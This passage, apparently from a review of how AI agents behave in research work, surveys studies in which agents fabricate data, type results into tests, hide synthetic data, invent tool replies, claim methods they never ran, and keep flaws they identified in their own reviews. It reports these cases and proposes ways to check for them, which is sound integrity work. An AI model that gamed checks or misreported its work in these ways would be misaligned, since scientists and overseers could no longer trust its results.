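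A simplified calculation is a different problem. In a nuclear physics task, an agent replaced a full set of coupled equations with a single particle moving in a fixed potential. The total binding energies and radii were reasonably accurate, but the energies of individual particles were off by 6 to 14 MeV, far outside the 0.5 MeV tolerance. Those numbers came from a real calculation, so they are a silent error. If the agent also claims to have solved the full equations, that claim is a bluff.

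The best system in *PRBench*, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 92% for delivering everything the task asked for and 21% for the accuracy of its data. A complete set of files is therefore weak evidence of a correct result. *PRBench* reports fabrication in "several tasks" but does not give a rate.

The same thing has happened in astronomy. The agents in Zhou's pipeline that typed results into test files (see the section on code) also claimed the results came from real data. Some of their documentation described test items that did not exist. Most such problems arose when an agent had nearly used up its allowed submissions or when input data were missing. In one case, the coding agent saw that the synthetic data it needed for a test did not exist and asked the lead agent what to do. The lead agent declined to generate any, and the final test used hand-picked tables.

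### Missing data and permission to fail

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested seven models on 33 tasks that nobody could complete honestly. In three of them, the agent had to write a report from a data file that was empty or far too short. The files were supposed to contain machine sensor readings, electricity demand and ocean measurements. Each model tried each of these three tasks three times under each of two sets of instructions, for 63 runs per set.

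The first set forbade the agent to ask questions or to stop because of "errors, missing data, or uncertainty". The agent had a command for leaving an unsolvable task, but the command's description called this a "project failure". The second set left out the ban on stopping and reporting failure.

| Outcome | Failure forbidden | Failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Report from synthetic data, not disclosed | 13 (20.6%) | 2 (3.2%) |
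| Report from synthetic data, disclosed | 23 (36.5%) | 33 (52.4%) |
| All reports from synthetic data | 36 (57.1%) | 35 (55.6%) |
| Other outcomes | 27 (42.9%) | 28 (44.4%) |

The instructions made almost no difference to how often agents replaced the missing data, but a large difference to how often they hid it. Lifting the ban on synthetic data almost eliminated undisclosed cases, yet more than half of the runs still ended in a report about data that did not exist. Measuring the effect of the ban therefore requires counting both the total number of cases and the number that agents did not disclose.

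Only the undisclosed cases are fabrication in the sense used so far, because the others do not present the data as real. But disclosure helps only people who read it, and Yang and colleagues found that agents often mentioned a limitation in a separate section and left the main findings, tables and recommendations unchanged. Someone who copies a number from such a table into another paper does not copy the warning with it.

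In one of the undisclosed cases, Claude 4.6 Sonnet had a sensor file that contained nine column headings and no data. The agent reported loading 2,400 rows, named four machines, gave a vibration level of 3.50 mm/s and drew up a maintenance schedule. This was the model's only case of outright misconduct in the benchmark's main test, and every other model had more.

The experiment is effectively smaller than 63 runs, because nearly every model made the same decision about synthetic data each time it repeated a task. There are closer to 21 independent cases per set of instructions. In the first round, five of the 21 runs hid the synthetic data when failure was forbidden, compared with one when it was allowed. If the instructions had no effect, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 18% of the time. Yang and colleagues also graded the runs themselves and did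 not measure how well the graders agreed. They write that every model created synthetic data in all three tasks, but their table shows synthetic data in only 12 of 21 runs in the first round.

### When the data look complete

An agent can see that data are missing when it opens an empty file, but it may not be able to tell when a file has lost half its rows. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) compared these two situations by making tools fail on purpose. They gave four agents 30 short tasks involving files, databases and a simulated web server. Most runs, 2,100 in all, included one of nine faults. The table shows four of these faults.

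| What the tool returned | Correct answer | "Fabricated" answer | Failure reported, or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| "Permission denied" | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| "Login required" | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |

These faults affected different tools and tasks, so a second experiment kept the tool and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents gave "fabricated" answers in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result and 16.0% with a message that the data were unavailable. The gap between the first and last of these conditions was large for most agents but only four percentage points for the weakest, Llama-3.1-8B.

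Kaynar and colleagues count any wrong or unsupported value stated as fact, even if the agent didn't invent it. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up correctly and reported total revenue of $32,000, while the full table gave $48,750. This is a silent error, because the agent invented nothing. The study doesn't separate such cases from invented values, so its 38.3% can't be compared with the 20.6% in *SciIntegrity-Bench*.

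Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model, though both explain little of the variation in fabrication (6.1% and 3.8%, respectively). The choice of model still made a big difference. DeepSeek-V4 gave "fabricated" answers in 5.5% of all runs with a fault, compared with 19% to 26% for the other three agents. But even DeepSeek-V4 did so in 27% of the runs with partial data.

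In these tests, agents that repeated a visibly failing call at least three times gave a "fabricated" answer in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that did so once or not at all. This doesn't show that retrying reduces fabrication. A call that returns partial data appears to have worked, so runs with such calls mostly fall into the second group and raise its rate.

### Flaws that agents found and left in

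An agent can also find the problem itself and publish the result anyway. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and software on 100 research tasks from seven fields. In each run, the agent went from an idea to a report, then reviewed its own work. Another AI agent then checked the reports, code and logs for 45 kinds of failure.

The most common problem, found in 660 of the 800 runs (82.5%), was that the agent identified a severe flaw in its review and delivered the report without fixing it. A run counts even if the agent fixed nine flaws and left one, so the figure is not the share of flaws left uncorrected. It also does not measure how often agents fabricated results.

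In one run, the agent compared two ways of forecasting how much heating and cooling buildings need. The abstract opened with the result that a simple model had a 22.4% lower error than a neural network. But the neural network had an R² of 0.076, meaning it explained less than 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent noted that more than 60% was typical. Its review called the comparison "uninterpretable" because the network was almost certainly broken. The agent didn't retrain the network or change the abstract.

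*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) compares such reviews with those of human experts in two projects. An expert objected that the five traits in one study "appear hand-picked". The agent's own final review had already called them "hand-picked" and "the friendliest possible case". Agents can therefore recognise a serious weakness, at least when asked for a review.

The 82.5% is uncertain. In 50 runs that human experts also labelled, the experts had not found about 15% of the failures the AI judge reported. That 15% covers all 45 kinds of failure, and Fei and colleagues have less confidence in the labels for the group that includes this kind. The review was also the last stage of a run with a fixed budget, so some agents may have had too little time left to repair anything.

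In the same study, invented numbers were rarer than other unsupported claims. The judge found invented results in 3% of the runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and by Claude Sonnet 5, and in 36% of those by Qwen3.7-Max. In 72% of runs across all eight systems, it found code that differed fundamentally from the method the agent claimed to use, and in 61% it found claims that it could not trace to any code or log. According to Fei and colleagues, such unsupported claims were about equally common in strong and weak systems. A newer model may therefore invent fewer numbers but still claim to have done work that it did not do.

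### Five explanations

Researchers have proposed several causes, and the experiments test some of them much better than others.

The most direct evidence concerns **instructions that forbid failure**. The comparison in *SciIntegrity-Bench* suggests that they increase concealment, although the sample is small. Kaynar and colleagues tested the opposite instruction, telling agents to report when data were unavailable and never to invent a value. "Fabricated" answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7% of runs, with almost no loss of correct ones. However, agents in *PRBench* still produced typed-in outputs when the tasks explicitly banned them.

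**Training that rewards completion** could explain why agents still created synthetic data when they were allowed to report failure. Yang and colleagues favour this explanation, arguing that training rewards models for continuing and counts stopping as failure, but they did not test it. The task in their second set of instructions still called for a report, and that request may have encouraged the agents to produce one. A proper test would compare versions of the same model, including one trained to decline impossible tasks.

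*PRBench* suggests **lost context** as the reason agents typed in outputs. During a long run, an agent writes and debugs so much code that it may stop following an early instruction. This is an inference from reading the runs, since nobody varied their length or repeated the instruction halfway through. Long runs can't explain every case, because agents also stated wrong answers as fact in tasks set by Kaynar and colleagues, which needed as few as two to seven tool calls.

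**Deference to the user** fits Schwartz's experience that Claude eventually gave the answer he seemed to want if he kept pressing. These tests provide little evidence about it, because nobody could press the agents while they worked. The agents may still have deferred to the request, which implied that usable data existed. Researchers could measure deference by giving agents the same data with different statements about the expected result.

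**Ordinary error** accounts for many of the wrong answers that agents give from partial data. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from writing out their reasoning, "fabricated" answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall, and from 38% to 52% with partial data. The overall share of correct answers stayed at about 45.5%, so the extra wrong answers replaced reports of failure. This suggests that writing out its reasoning gives an agent a chance to notice that something is missing.

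The effect of the honesty instruction supports this explanation, because an agent can obey an instruction to report missing data only if it notices that data are missing. The instruction reduced "fabricated" answers from 15% to 6% when the tool denied permission, but not when the data were partial (38% without the instruction and 40% with it).

No single cause explains all of these results. Some agents don't notice a problem, and others notice it but continue anyway, like the agent that called its own comparison uninterpretable. Telling agents that they may report failure can help only those that notice the problem.

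### From other fields to astronomy

Few of these tests involved astronomy. Two of the 30 tasks in *PRBench* concern general relativity or astrophysics. *SciIntegrity-Bench* has one astronomical task, in which agents had to separate variable sources from constant ones without using the test data to tune their method. The graders found no problem in any run of that task or of the two similar tasks from other fields.

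The situations that led to fabrication occur in astronomy. Denario created synthetic data when it could not read a file, and some telescope observations remain proprietary for a time. An agent can also easily get partial data by accident. Suppose an archive returns at most 2,000 rows per query, and an agent asks for the 864,268 nearby Gaia stars from the counting task in ReplicationBench. A count of 2,000 would look suspicious, but an average distance calculated from those rows might not. If the archive listed the nearest stars first, the average would be far too small.

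The percentages don't carry over to real projects in the same way, because the testers chose how often the agents met problems. The 20.6% in *SciIntegrity-Bench* applies only to tasks without usable data, under instructions that forbade failure. If one astronomical task in 20 lacked usable data and agents behaved the same way, about 1% of tasks would end with undisclosed synthetic data. Nobody has measured how often real projects meet such conditions.

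Some evidence from astronomy is encouraging. Zhou told the agents that they would not be penalized for reporting a failure, and they listed quantities they could not obtain as not measured. But the pipeline also rejected numbers without a recorded source, so the instruction may not be the reason they did this.

### Visible signs

Most of these problems leave signs in the code, the logs or the report. The table lists each sign with an innocent explanation, because no sign proves that a result is wrong.

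| Problem | What a reader may see | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data presented as real | More rows than the source file contains; objects missing from the source; code that generates "sample" data before the analysis | A test with artificial signals, or random numbers used to estimate uncertainties |
| Typed-in results | A figure script that never reads the simulation's output; final values written in the code; a real calculation that runs only if someone changes a setting | Published constants, or saved results from an earlier run |
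| Partial data | A round number of rows, such as exactly 2,000; dates or sky coverage that stop early | A deliberate selection described in the text |
| Bluff | A method in the text with no matching code; "verified" with no test in the log; a source as vague as "literature correlation" | Work done in another session or program |
| Silent error | Output that is zero almost everywhere; a sudden jump; values of an impossible size | A real physical effect |
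| Known flaw left in | A limitations section that contradicts the abstract | A flaw too small to affect the conclusion |

The vague source in the fourth row comes from *SciIntegrity-Bench*. Kimi 2.5 Pro filled gaps in an incomplete laboratory notebook with a centrifuge speed and a solvent, which it attributed to a "literature correlation" step. In another task, Qwen3.5 could not access an online service it was supposed to use and invented the service's reply, including a message number and usage figures. A detailed record can therefore be part of the fabrication, unless software outside the agent's control wrote it.

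Agents can also explain away visible signs of a possible error. In a combustion task, the flame speed in Kimi's data jumped from about 19.5 to 32.5 cm/s at a pressure where it should have kept falling. The agent split the data at the jump, fitted one part almost perfectly and offered four physical reasons for "two distinct combustion regimes". It never considered a measurement error. Astronomers should be equally wary when an agent readily explains such a jump in a light curve, particularly if it chose the dividing point after seeing the data.

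## Checking an agent's work

An agent can find a serious flaw when it reviews its own work and still leave the report unchanged, as happened in most of the runs that Fei and colleagues examined. They point out that such a review is just more text from the same model, and nothing in the system forces the agent to act on it. A check is more reliable if something outside the agent's control enforces it, such as a script that rejects the report or a scientist who refuses to sign it. Even an enforced check is limited to what the run contains, so if the agent never considered a second hypothesis, its files will have nothing to compare the first one with.

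### Eight steps

1. Before the run, write down what would count as a result, and allow the agent to report that it found none. In Zhou's search for a polarization delay, a delay counted only if chance would produce it less than 1% of the time and its uncertainty range excluded zero. Permission to fail is not enough by itself, because the agents that Yang and colleagues tested still replaced missing data.
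2. Keep the raw data where the agent can read but not change them. Record a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. Also compare the number of rows with the archive's own count, because the checksum of an incomplete download will match perfectly.
3. Run known-answer tests at several points, not at a single one as Mishra-Sharma's agent did for a while. These tests miss errors that appear only under conditions nobody tried.
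4. Test limiting cases and units. Zhou's instructions for new tools ask the coder to confirm that a result stays the same when the input is split and recombined. Such a test needs no published answer, so it also works for a new question. It misses errors that cancel in the chosen case.
5. Trace every number in the report to the code and data that produced it.
6. Repeat the analysis in a new session, starting from the raw data. A large difference shows that something is unstable, but agreement is weaker evidence. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined repeated answers by GPT-4.1, an older model, to hard multiple-choice science questions. When at least 80% of the answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.
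7. Get a review from a person or model that did not do the work. Provide the request, code and data, not only the agent's description of them.
8. Have a scientist inspect the decisive step, the one that would change the conclusion if it were wrong.

Some software teams already enforce parts of this. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes rules for a program that predicts how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through fusion reactors. The program has more than 38 test cases with known solutions or measurements. An automatic system runs them all on every change and sends back any change that fails. Each change also includes a record of what the AI did, with a log of the conversation.

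### An invented transit search

Injection tests check a search program against known answers. The astronomer adds artificial signals to real data and counts how many the program finds.

An astronomer has an agent write a program to search the light curves of 10,000 stars for transits. A light curve is a record of a star's brightness over time, and a transit is a dip caused by a planet. To test the program, she uses a separate one to add an artificial transit to each of 100 real light curves, and hides the list of them from the agent. The agent's program finds 80 of the artificial transits. She then runs it on 500 other real light curves, unaltered, and it reports ten signals.

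| Number | What it tells her |
|---|---|
| 80 of 100 recovered | The program finds about 80% of transits like the ones she added; with 100 trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 87% |
| 20 missed | Where the program loses planets, if she follows each one through its steps |
| 10 signals in 500 controls | About 2% of stars without an added transit produce a signal; the true rate could be from about 1% to 3.6% |

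The 80% is an average over the planets she chose. Suppose half the dips were deep and half shallow, and the program found all 50 deep ones but only 30 of the shallow ones. Its recovery rate for shallow dips would be 60%. If it then found 12 real planets with shallow dips, she should estimate that there are 12/0.6 = 20 in the data, whereas using the 80% average would give her 15.

The recovery rate doesn't measure false alarms. A program that flagged every star would recover all 100 transits, so she also needs the control set. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the full search of 10,000 stars would produce about 200 false alarms. If 100 of the stars have a planet of this kind, the program will find about 80 of those planets, and only about 29% of the signals on her list will be real. She should also look at each of the ten control signals, since one of them might come from an undiscovered planet.

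Adding artificial transits to real light curves tests the search program on data that include each star's own flickering and the telescope's faults. But the test can't reveal a mistake that the artificial transits share with the program. If both use the same wrong shape for a dip, the share of transits the program recovers will be misleadingly high.

Astronomers used such tests long before they had agents. *Exoplanet transit search at the detection limit* (2026) tested a search program on data from 5,000 stars observed by Kepler, with and without an artificial planet's signal. It compared versions of the program at the same 1% false-alarm rate. One extra test for false signals raised the chance of detecting a planet by 17%, and another raised it by a further 52%. Without the fixed rate, a looser threshold alone could have produced a similar gain.

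The missed signals can show which step of a search wrongly rejects planets. The search in *Determining the impact of post-main-sequence stellar evolution* (2025) had 14,860 candidates, and its light-curve checks rejected 76% of them. The same checks rejected only 2.38% of the artificial planets, so they removed few genuine signals of the kind injected. The next step, which fitted a transit model, wrongly rejected 6.4% of the artificial planets it received.

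Searching for known planets is another test, but usually an easier one. The search in *At the stellar noise frontier* (2026) recovered all 16 known planets in ten systems with no false positives. Those stars' brightness scattered by about 1,800 parts per million, compared with 4,800 for the stars in the survey, and the planets' signals were much stronger than those of the survey's candidates. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the search finds faint signals in noisy data.

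### Zhou's planted defects

Zhou's pipeline keeps the analysis tools its agents write, so an error in one tool can affect many later results. Each new tool first goes through seven automatic checks. These confirm, for example, that its tests pass and give the same outcome twice, and scan the files for signs of invented values. A model from another company then reviews the code, and a person decides whether to add the tool to the trusted version of the toolkit. Injection tests, which measure how well a search finds planets, can be adapted to measure how well a checking system like this finds errors.

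Zhou planted 65 defects, one at a time, in copies of the toolkit. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed whatever passed the automatic checks.

| Planted defect | Number | Stopped by automatic checks | Stopped by review | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented values | 14 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong result that a test exposes | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong result that the tests miss | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Tests that check nothing | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
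| Hidden limits, such as a plausible fixed constant | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Missing test file or description | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Other defects that automatic checks can't see | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| All | 65 | 18 | 46 | 1 |

The automatic checks stopped a wrong result only if the tool came with a test that exposed it. They can confirm that the tests pass, but judging whether the tests are any good requires reading the code. The reviewer did this well, and in 44 of its 46 rejections it named the defect that Zhou had planted.

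The success rate would probably be lower in real work. Eleven of the defects were errors that a reviewing model had already flagged during Zhou's analyses, so such models can find them. The sample is also small, and one miss in 47 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 11%.

The reviewer also rejected 40 of 69 changes without a planted defect. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 changes that pass the automatic checks are defective, and that these rates hold. The reviewer would then make these decisions:

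| | Rejected | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 defective changes | 98 | 2 |
| 900 sound changes | 522 | 378 |

Only 98 of the 620 rejections would concern a real defect of this kind, while two of the 380 approved changes would contain one. An approval is therefore much stronger evidence than a rejection. Still, most of the objections to changes in which Zhou had planted no defect pointed to real weaknesses, usually incomplete tests.

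### A strict reviewer or a lenient one

Zhou repeated the review with eight models from five companies. They caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached them, and rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 sound changes. The three GPT models caught the most defects but also rejected the most sound changes. Zhou chose the strictest of them, because a false rejection uses only one more review and one of the coder's five attempts, while a missed defect stays in the toolkit.

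When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the same tool ten times from scratch, three trials ended without an approved tool because the reviewer still had an objection after the fifth and final attempt. Sonnet's trials had a median cost of US$82, compared with US$6.50 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose five trials all succeeded. Most of that difference came from the coding, as the lead agent and the reviewer together cost roughly US$6 to US$9 per trial in both cases. The planted-defect experiment cost US$259.

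The GPT models also gave different verdicts on identical code. In both later runs that included the one defect that had escaped review, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected it. A second review could therefore catch more defects, but requiring two approvals would also block more sound code. If the two verdicts were independent, the share of sound changes rejected would rise from 58% to 82%. The true figure would probably be lower, because two verdicts on the same code are unlikely to be fully independent.

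The reviewer may not need to come from a different company. In five trials, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote the tool and GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same company, reviewed it. Sol rejected an average of 2.8 submissions per trial, at least as many as for any other coder. The rejections show no sign of favouritism, but the sample is small, and Zhou did not measure how many defects Sol missed in Terra's code.

Dong and Chen use a similar sequence of scripted checks and outside review in *CrossAudit* (2026). They caution that the record shows only that a model from a second company assessed each step against stated rules, not that the step is scientifically correct. For now, even the reviewing model's company is self-declared.

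### Where a number came from

Zhou's pipeline runs a second check when an agent submits a report. A program accepts a number only if it appears in the recorded output of an approved tool that the report cites, if it appears in the user's request, or if the report gives its location in a cited paper. Output from synthetic data and calculations an agent made outside the approved tools don't count.

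In one repeat of the Cygnus X-1 analysis, no approved tool could fit the required model, so an agent calculated two polarization values with its own commands. The lead agent left out both values because the fit had not subtracted the background, though the provenance rule would also have excluded them. The report listed both as not measured.

Provenance shows where a number came from, but a faulty tool can produce a wrong value with a complete record. The pipeline's low polarization values for Cygnus X-1 all passed the check, which could not show whether they or the published values were biased. A correct number can also lack provenance. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), which describes agents for Earth science, reports that one agent gave an inland city's distance from the coast as about 392 kilometres. The figure was roughly right, but none of the supplied data contained it.

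The same project had clearer cases of fabrication. After a download failed, agents put random numbers in variables named like climate model output. An automatic check now stops any run that does this. In one literature review, seven of the 21 article identifiers had not appeared in any search result the agent saw, so the software now compares every identifier with the sources the agent retrieved.

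An agent can also report a real number for the wrong thing. For example, its files may give an error of 0.31 for model A and 0.27 for model B, but its report gives 0.27 for model A. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, found that this mistake is more common than inventing numbers. They hand-labelled 256 numerical claims in 18 machine-written papers from fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, run or measure.

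A program that only checks whether a number appears in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed values. Zhou's check is stricter because it requires the report to cite a particular output, but it doesn't confirm that the agent took the number from the right place in that output.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that also compares the words around a claim with the labels in the files. It certified 85 claims, and human readers could trace 78 of them. Those 85 were only about a quarter of the claims it examined, and most of the rest were traceable too. A person should therefore check any claim that fails to match, and the failure should not count as evidence of misconduct. A language model given the same files recognised more of the traceable claims but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

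A scientist without such software can add a line to the notes for each number in the abstract, giving the script, input file, run, and row or variable it came from. The run is the easiest to forget, but it is needed because an agent may have left ten versions of the same table.

### Asking the same model to check again

Asking an agent to check its work again takes little effort, and it often helped in Schwartz's project. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) confirms that models have some ability to find their own mistakes, though the model tested was better at detecting errors from elsewhere. On a sensitivity score where guessing gets 0, it scored 1.78 on its own wrong answers, 2.57 on plausible wrong answers written by another model, and 5.08 on answers to an unrelated question. Part of the gap may exist because a model makes its own errors on questions that are hard for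 it.

Letting the model revise its answers based on its own verdict is riskier. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models checked their solutions and revised the ones they judged wrong. Over several rounds, this broke more answers than it fixed in most cases. A model that flags more of its wrong answers also tends to flag more correct ones.

Reviewing the work in a new session might help, because the reviewer no longer sees the conversation in which it defended its answer. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Song found that a review in a new session did better than a second review in the original one. But a later reanalysis in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) weakens the broader case for new sessions. After Song excluded one run because its records might not be unedited model output, a new session scored 28.6% and a single review in the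 original session scored 27.1% on a measure that rewards finding errors and penalises false alarms, a difference that chance could explain.

It makes sense to run repeated checks to collect possible errors, then use a test or a person's judgment to decide which ones to fix. A narrow request, such as "show that this expression has units of energy", also produces something a scientist can inspect, unlike a reply that everything is correct.

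### Written honesty rules

A rule such as "never invent data" can reduce fabrication but does not reliably prevent it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that an instruction to verify values reduced fabrication in all three models tested, though the reduction was statistically significant in only two. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), agents tried to set up software that needed a missing component. They fabricated the component in all 16 runs without a rule against it, and in 15 of 24 runs with one.

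The agent obeyed the rule less often than even that reduction suggests. In the nine runs without fabrication, the agent refused five times and reached its step limit four times. The rule seemed to work better in a short set of instructions, where the agent fabricated the component in three of eight runs, than in a long one, where it did so in six of eight. The experiment used one model, Qwen3.5 Plus, and groups of eight runs are too small to show how much length matters.

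Agents can also break rules that conflict with their other instructions. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents were asked about a confidential reason for their actions. When a paragraph asking for honesty was added, 28 of 100 agents made false claims, compared with 30 without it. A research request seldom involves secrecy, but an agent that must both finish a report and admit missing data faces a similar conflict. Schwartz also wrote honesty rules into Claude's instruction file, including a ban on phrases that skip steps. He says they helped a little, but not enough.

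Changing the tools may help more than adding rules. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* compared tools that reported an error with tools that reported success but returned nothing usable. Agents fabricated a value in at most 1.2% of cases when the tool reported an error, and in up to 46.5% when it reported success, depending on the fault and the instructions. An archive tool that stops with an error when a download is incomplete should therefore be safer than one that returns half a table without an error.

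### Agreement among models

Agreement between different models is useful if they make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) explains that independent errors scatter over many wrong answers, so the right answer tends to get the most votes. If the models share a misconception, they can all choose the same wrong answer, and counting votes won't reveal the error.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far three strong models depart from independence. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had to pick the better of two responses, and were right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean independent errors. The number of independent judges they are worth is

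n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. With an error rate of 8%, two independent judges would both be wrong in 0.64% of cases. At a correlation of 0.56, the figure is about 4.8%, so when one judge is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time. Taking a majority vote of the three gave an accuracy of 93.3%, barely better than a single judge.

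Using better models doesn't solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues got more independent votes by adding weaker models, but the larger group's majority was slightly less accurate. Their models judged responses rather than doing physics, so errors in a calculation could be more or less correlated. All three models in Schwartz's project missed the same terms, so shared errors do occur in physics calculations.

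A second model may be more useful for reviewing work than for voting on answers. Song planted 150 errors in 30 samples of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) that Claude Opus 4.6 had probably written. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from using two different models. The study has a single author and has not been peer reviewed, and Song could not verify some of the records.

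Even the better pair missed 65 of the 150 errors, while Zhou's reviewer missed one of 47. The two results are hard to compare because Zhou's reviewer could read the whole toolkit, the instructions and the automatic check results, while some of Song's reviewers saw only the finished piece. Song also matched reports to errors by location and keywords, which may have missed some correct reports. Neither rate will necessarily hold for a new analysis, so a group that relies on a reviewing model should plant a few errors of its own to see how many the model finds.

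### The decisive step

Several agents can appear to check a result without doing so. In Zhou's search for a polarization delay, two analyst agents both had access to the data, but one calculated every result and the other only plotted them again, so their agreement didn't help confirm the results. The reviewing agent did check the code against the published formula. But it also wrote that the paper that published the formula explains why some of the correlation values were larger than 1, which the paper doesn't discuss.

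A scientist can find the decisive step by changing one choice at a time and seeing which change alters the conclusion. For the Cygnus X-1 measurement, it was how the analysis weighted each X-ray. For the comparison of polarization and hardness, it was whether to correct for absorption. For Schwartz, it was the factorization formula. These steps are worth reading closely even if every test passes, because a test usually relies on the choice without checking it.

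The quality rules that Bhave and colleagues follow require an independent human reviewer, so no agent can fill that role, even one built to criticise other agents' work. The requirement comes from standards for nuclear software, not from an experiment comparing people with models. Human-written code in Zhou's toolkit had errors too. A human reviewer can take responsibility for the result, but needs time to read the code, and Zhou has not yet measured how long it takes a person to verify one tool.

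## Deciding what to delegate

Delegating a task saves time only if the agent saves more hours than the scientist spends checking its work. The best-known estimate of the time saved comes from Schwartz, who finished his C-parameter paper with Claude in two weeks. He thinks it would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a second-year graduate student.

### How much time Claude saved

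Schwartz says Claude sped up his research tenfold, but the factor depends on the comparison. The last two rows of the table count only his own hours. They assume he would have worked 40 hours a week alone, or met a student for one hour a week.

| Comparison | Without Claude | With Claude | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, calendar time | 3–5 months | 2 weeks | 6.5 to 11 |
| With a student, calendar time | 1–2 years | 2 weeks | 26 to 52 |
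| Alone, Schwartz's hours | 520–870 | 50–60 | 9 to 17 |
| With a student, Schwartz's hours | 52–104 | 50–60 | 0.9 to 2 |

If the assumption about meetings is roughly right, Claude saved Schwartz little of his own time compared with supervising a student. The paper came out much sooner, but no student learned how to do the calculation.

All the figures for work without Claude are Schwartz's estimates, because those projects never took place. Pattison's *The ‘atomic bomb’ of AI-driven science* reports similar estimates from a Harvard panel in April 2026 (about four months alone and up to two years for a student), but Schwartz was on the panel, so they aren't independent. He also knew how to solve this problem, and an average over all his projects would have to include the hours spent on the ambitious ones that failed. But he didn't let himself edit Claude's files, which probably slowed him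 down.

In a more recent example, reported in NDTV Profit's *If Claude Can Do The Technical Work, What Should Scientists Learn?*, Claude took about 20 minutes to reproduce the results of one of Schwartz's papers, for which the coding had taken him weeks. He had already worked out what to calculate, so the speed-up applies to repeating research, not to doing it the first time.

To measure an agent's effect fairly, researchers would assign similar projects at random to scientists working with and without one. They would count every hour, including time spent on checks and failed attempts, and have experts grade the results without knowing which group produced them.

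### The graduate-student comparison

Schwartz puts language models at the level of a first-year graduate student in August 2025, when GPT-5 could do the coursework for almost any Harvard course, and Claude Opus 4.5 at second-year level that December. "By blunt extrapolation", he expects models to reach doctoral or postdoctoral level around March 2027. This is consistent with the pace between his two ratings. At one graduate year every four months, models would reach the fifth year by December 2026 and a first postdoc the following spring.

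That line runs through two points, one measuring coursework and the other a closely supervised project. The later years of a PhD involve different work again. Schwartz himself says that older students choose their direction, decide which approximations matter and sometimes realise that the original question was wrong. Claude was also more uneven than the comparison suggests. It was far faster than a student at standard checks, but Schwartz says no student would have handed him a full draft after three days and called it perfect.

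Several results from 2026 are relevant to the forecast. Strominger had been stuck on a conjecture about gluons and wasn't sure he could solve it without unlimited time. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer and an internal OpenAI model proved it in 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week analyzing the solution, checking it by hand and writing the paper.

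Giorgio Parisi, a Nobel laureate, and Francesco Zamponi were working on a problem about jamming, in which loose particles suddenly lock into a rigid packing. Numerical work had shown very precisely that two exponents in the theory add up to 1, but nobody had proved it. Spider's Web's *Noblista użył Claude’a do fizyki. Tak powstał nowy dowód* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 largely derived the proof with minimal supervision. The two physicists found inaccuracies in an early version, and the model corrected them.

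*Some HEP-TH News*, a post on a Columbia University blog, describes a calculation done with even less guidance. A physicist had challenged AI companies to compute a collision formula to nine loops in a simplified relative of the theory of the strong force. Staff at Anthropic gave Claude a one-sentence problem and then mostly told it to keep going. Claude apparently used known methods, and the calculation cost one to two thousand dollars. Lance Dixon, who had techniques for validating such a result, confirmed the answer.

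Models may already do work respectable for a postdoc on well-defined calculations. In all three cases, somebody had stated precisely what to calculate or prove. Two of the three also involved staff of the company that made the model, and that company has little reason to publicise failures.

AI agents have improved less at choosing research questions. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist* summarises a post by Schwartz from 1 October 2026, in which he reports 36 manuscripts in 18 fields in three months. Many of Claude's results were correct but unremarkable. An ecologist told him that one would probably "be met with a shrug", then helped him turn it into a better model. Schwartz still doesn't trust Claude to judge what is interesting. He also says he tends to agree with it in unfamiliar fields. An expert's record of catching errors in one field is therefore weak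 evidence of how well they would supervise an agent in another.

The forecast may already have come true if "doctoral level" only means carrying out a hard calculation that somebody else has posed. But nothing here shows that models are close to being able to choose a worthwhile thesis problem and know when to abandon it.

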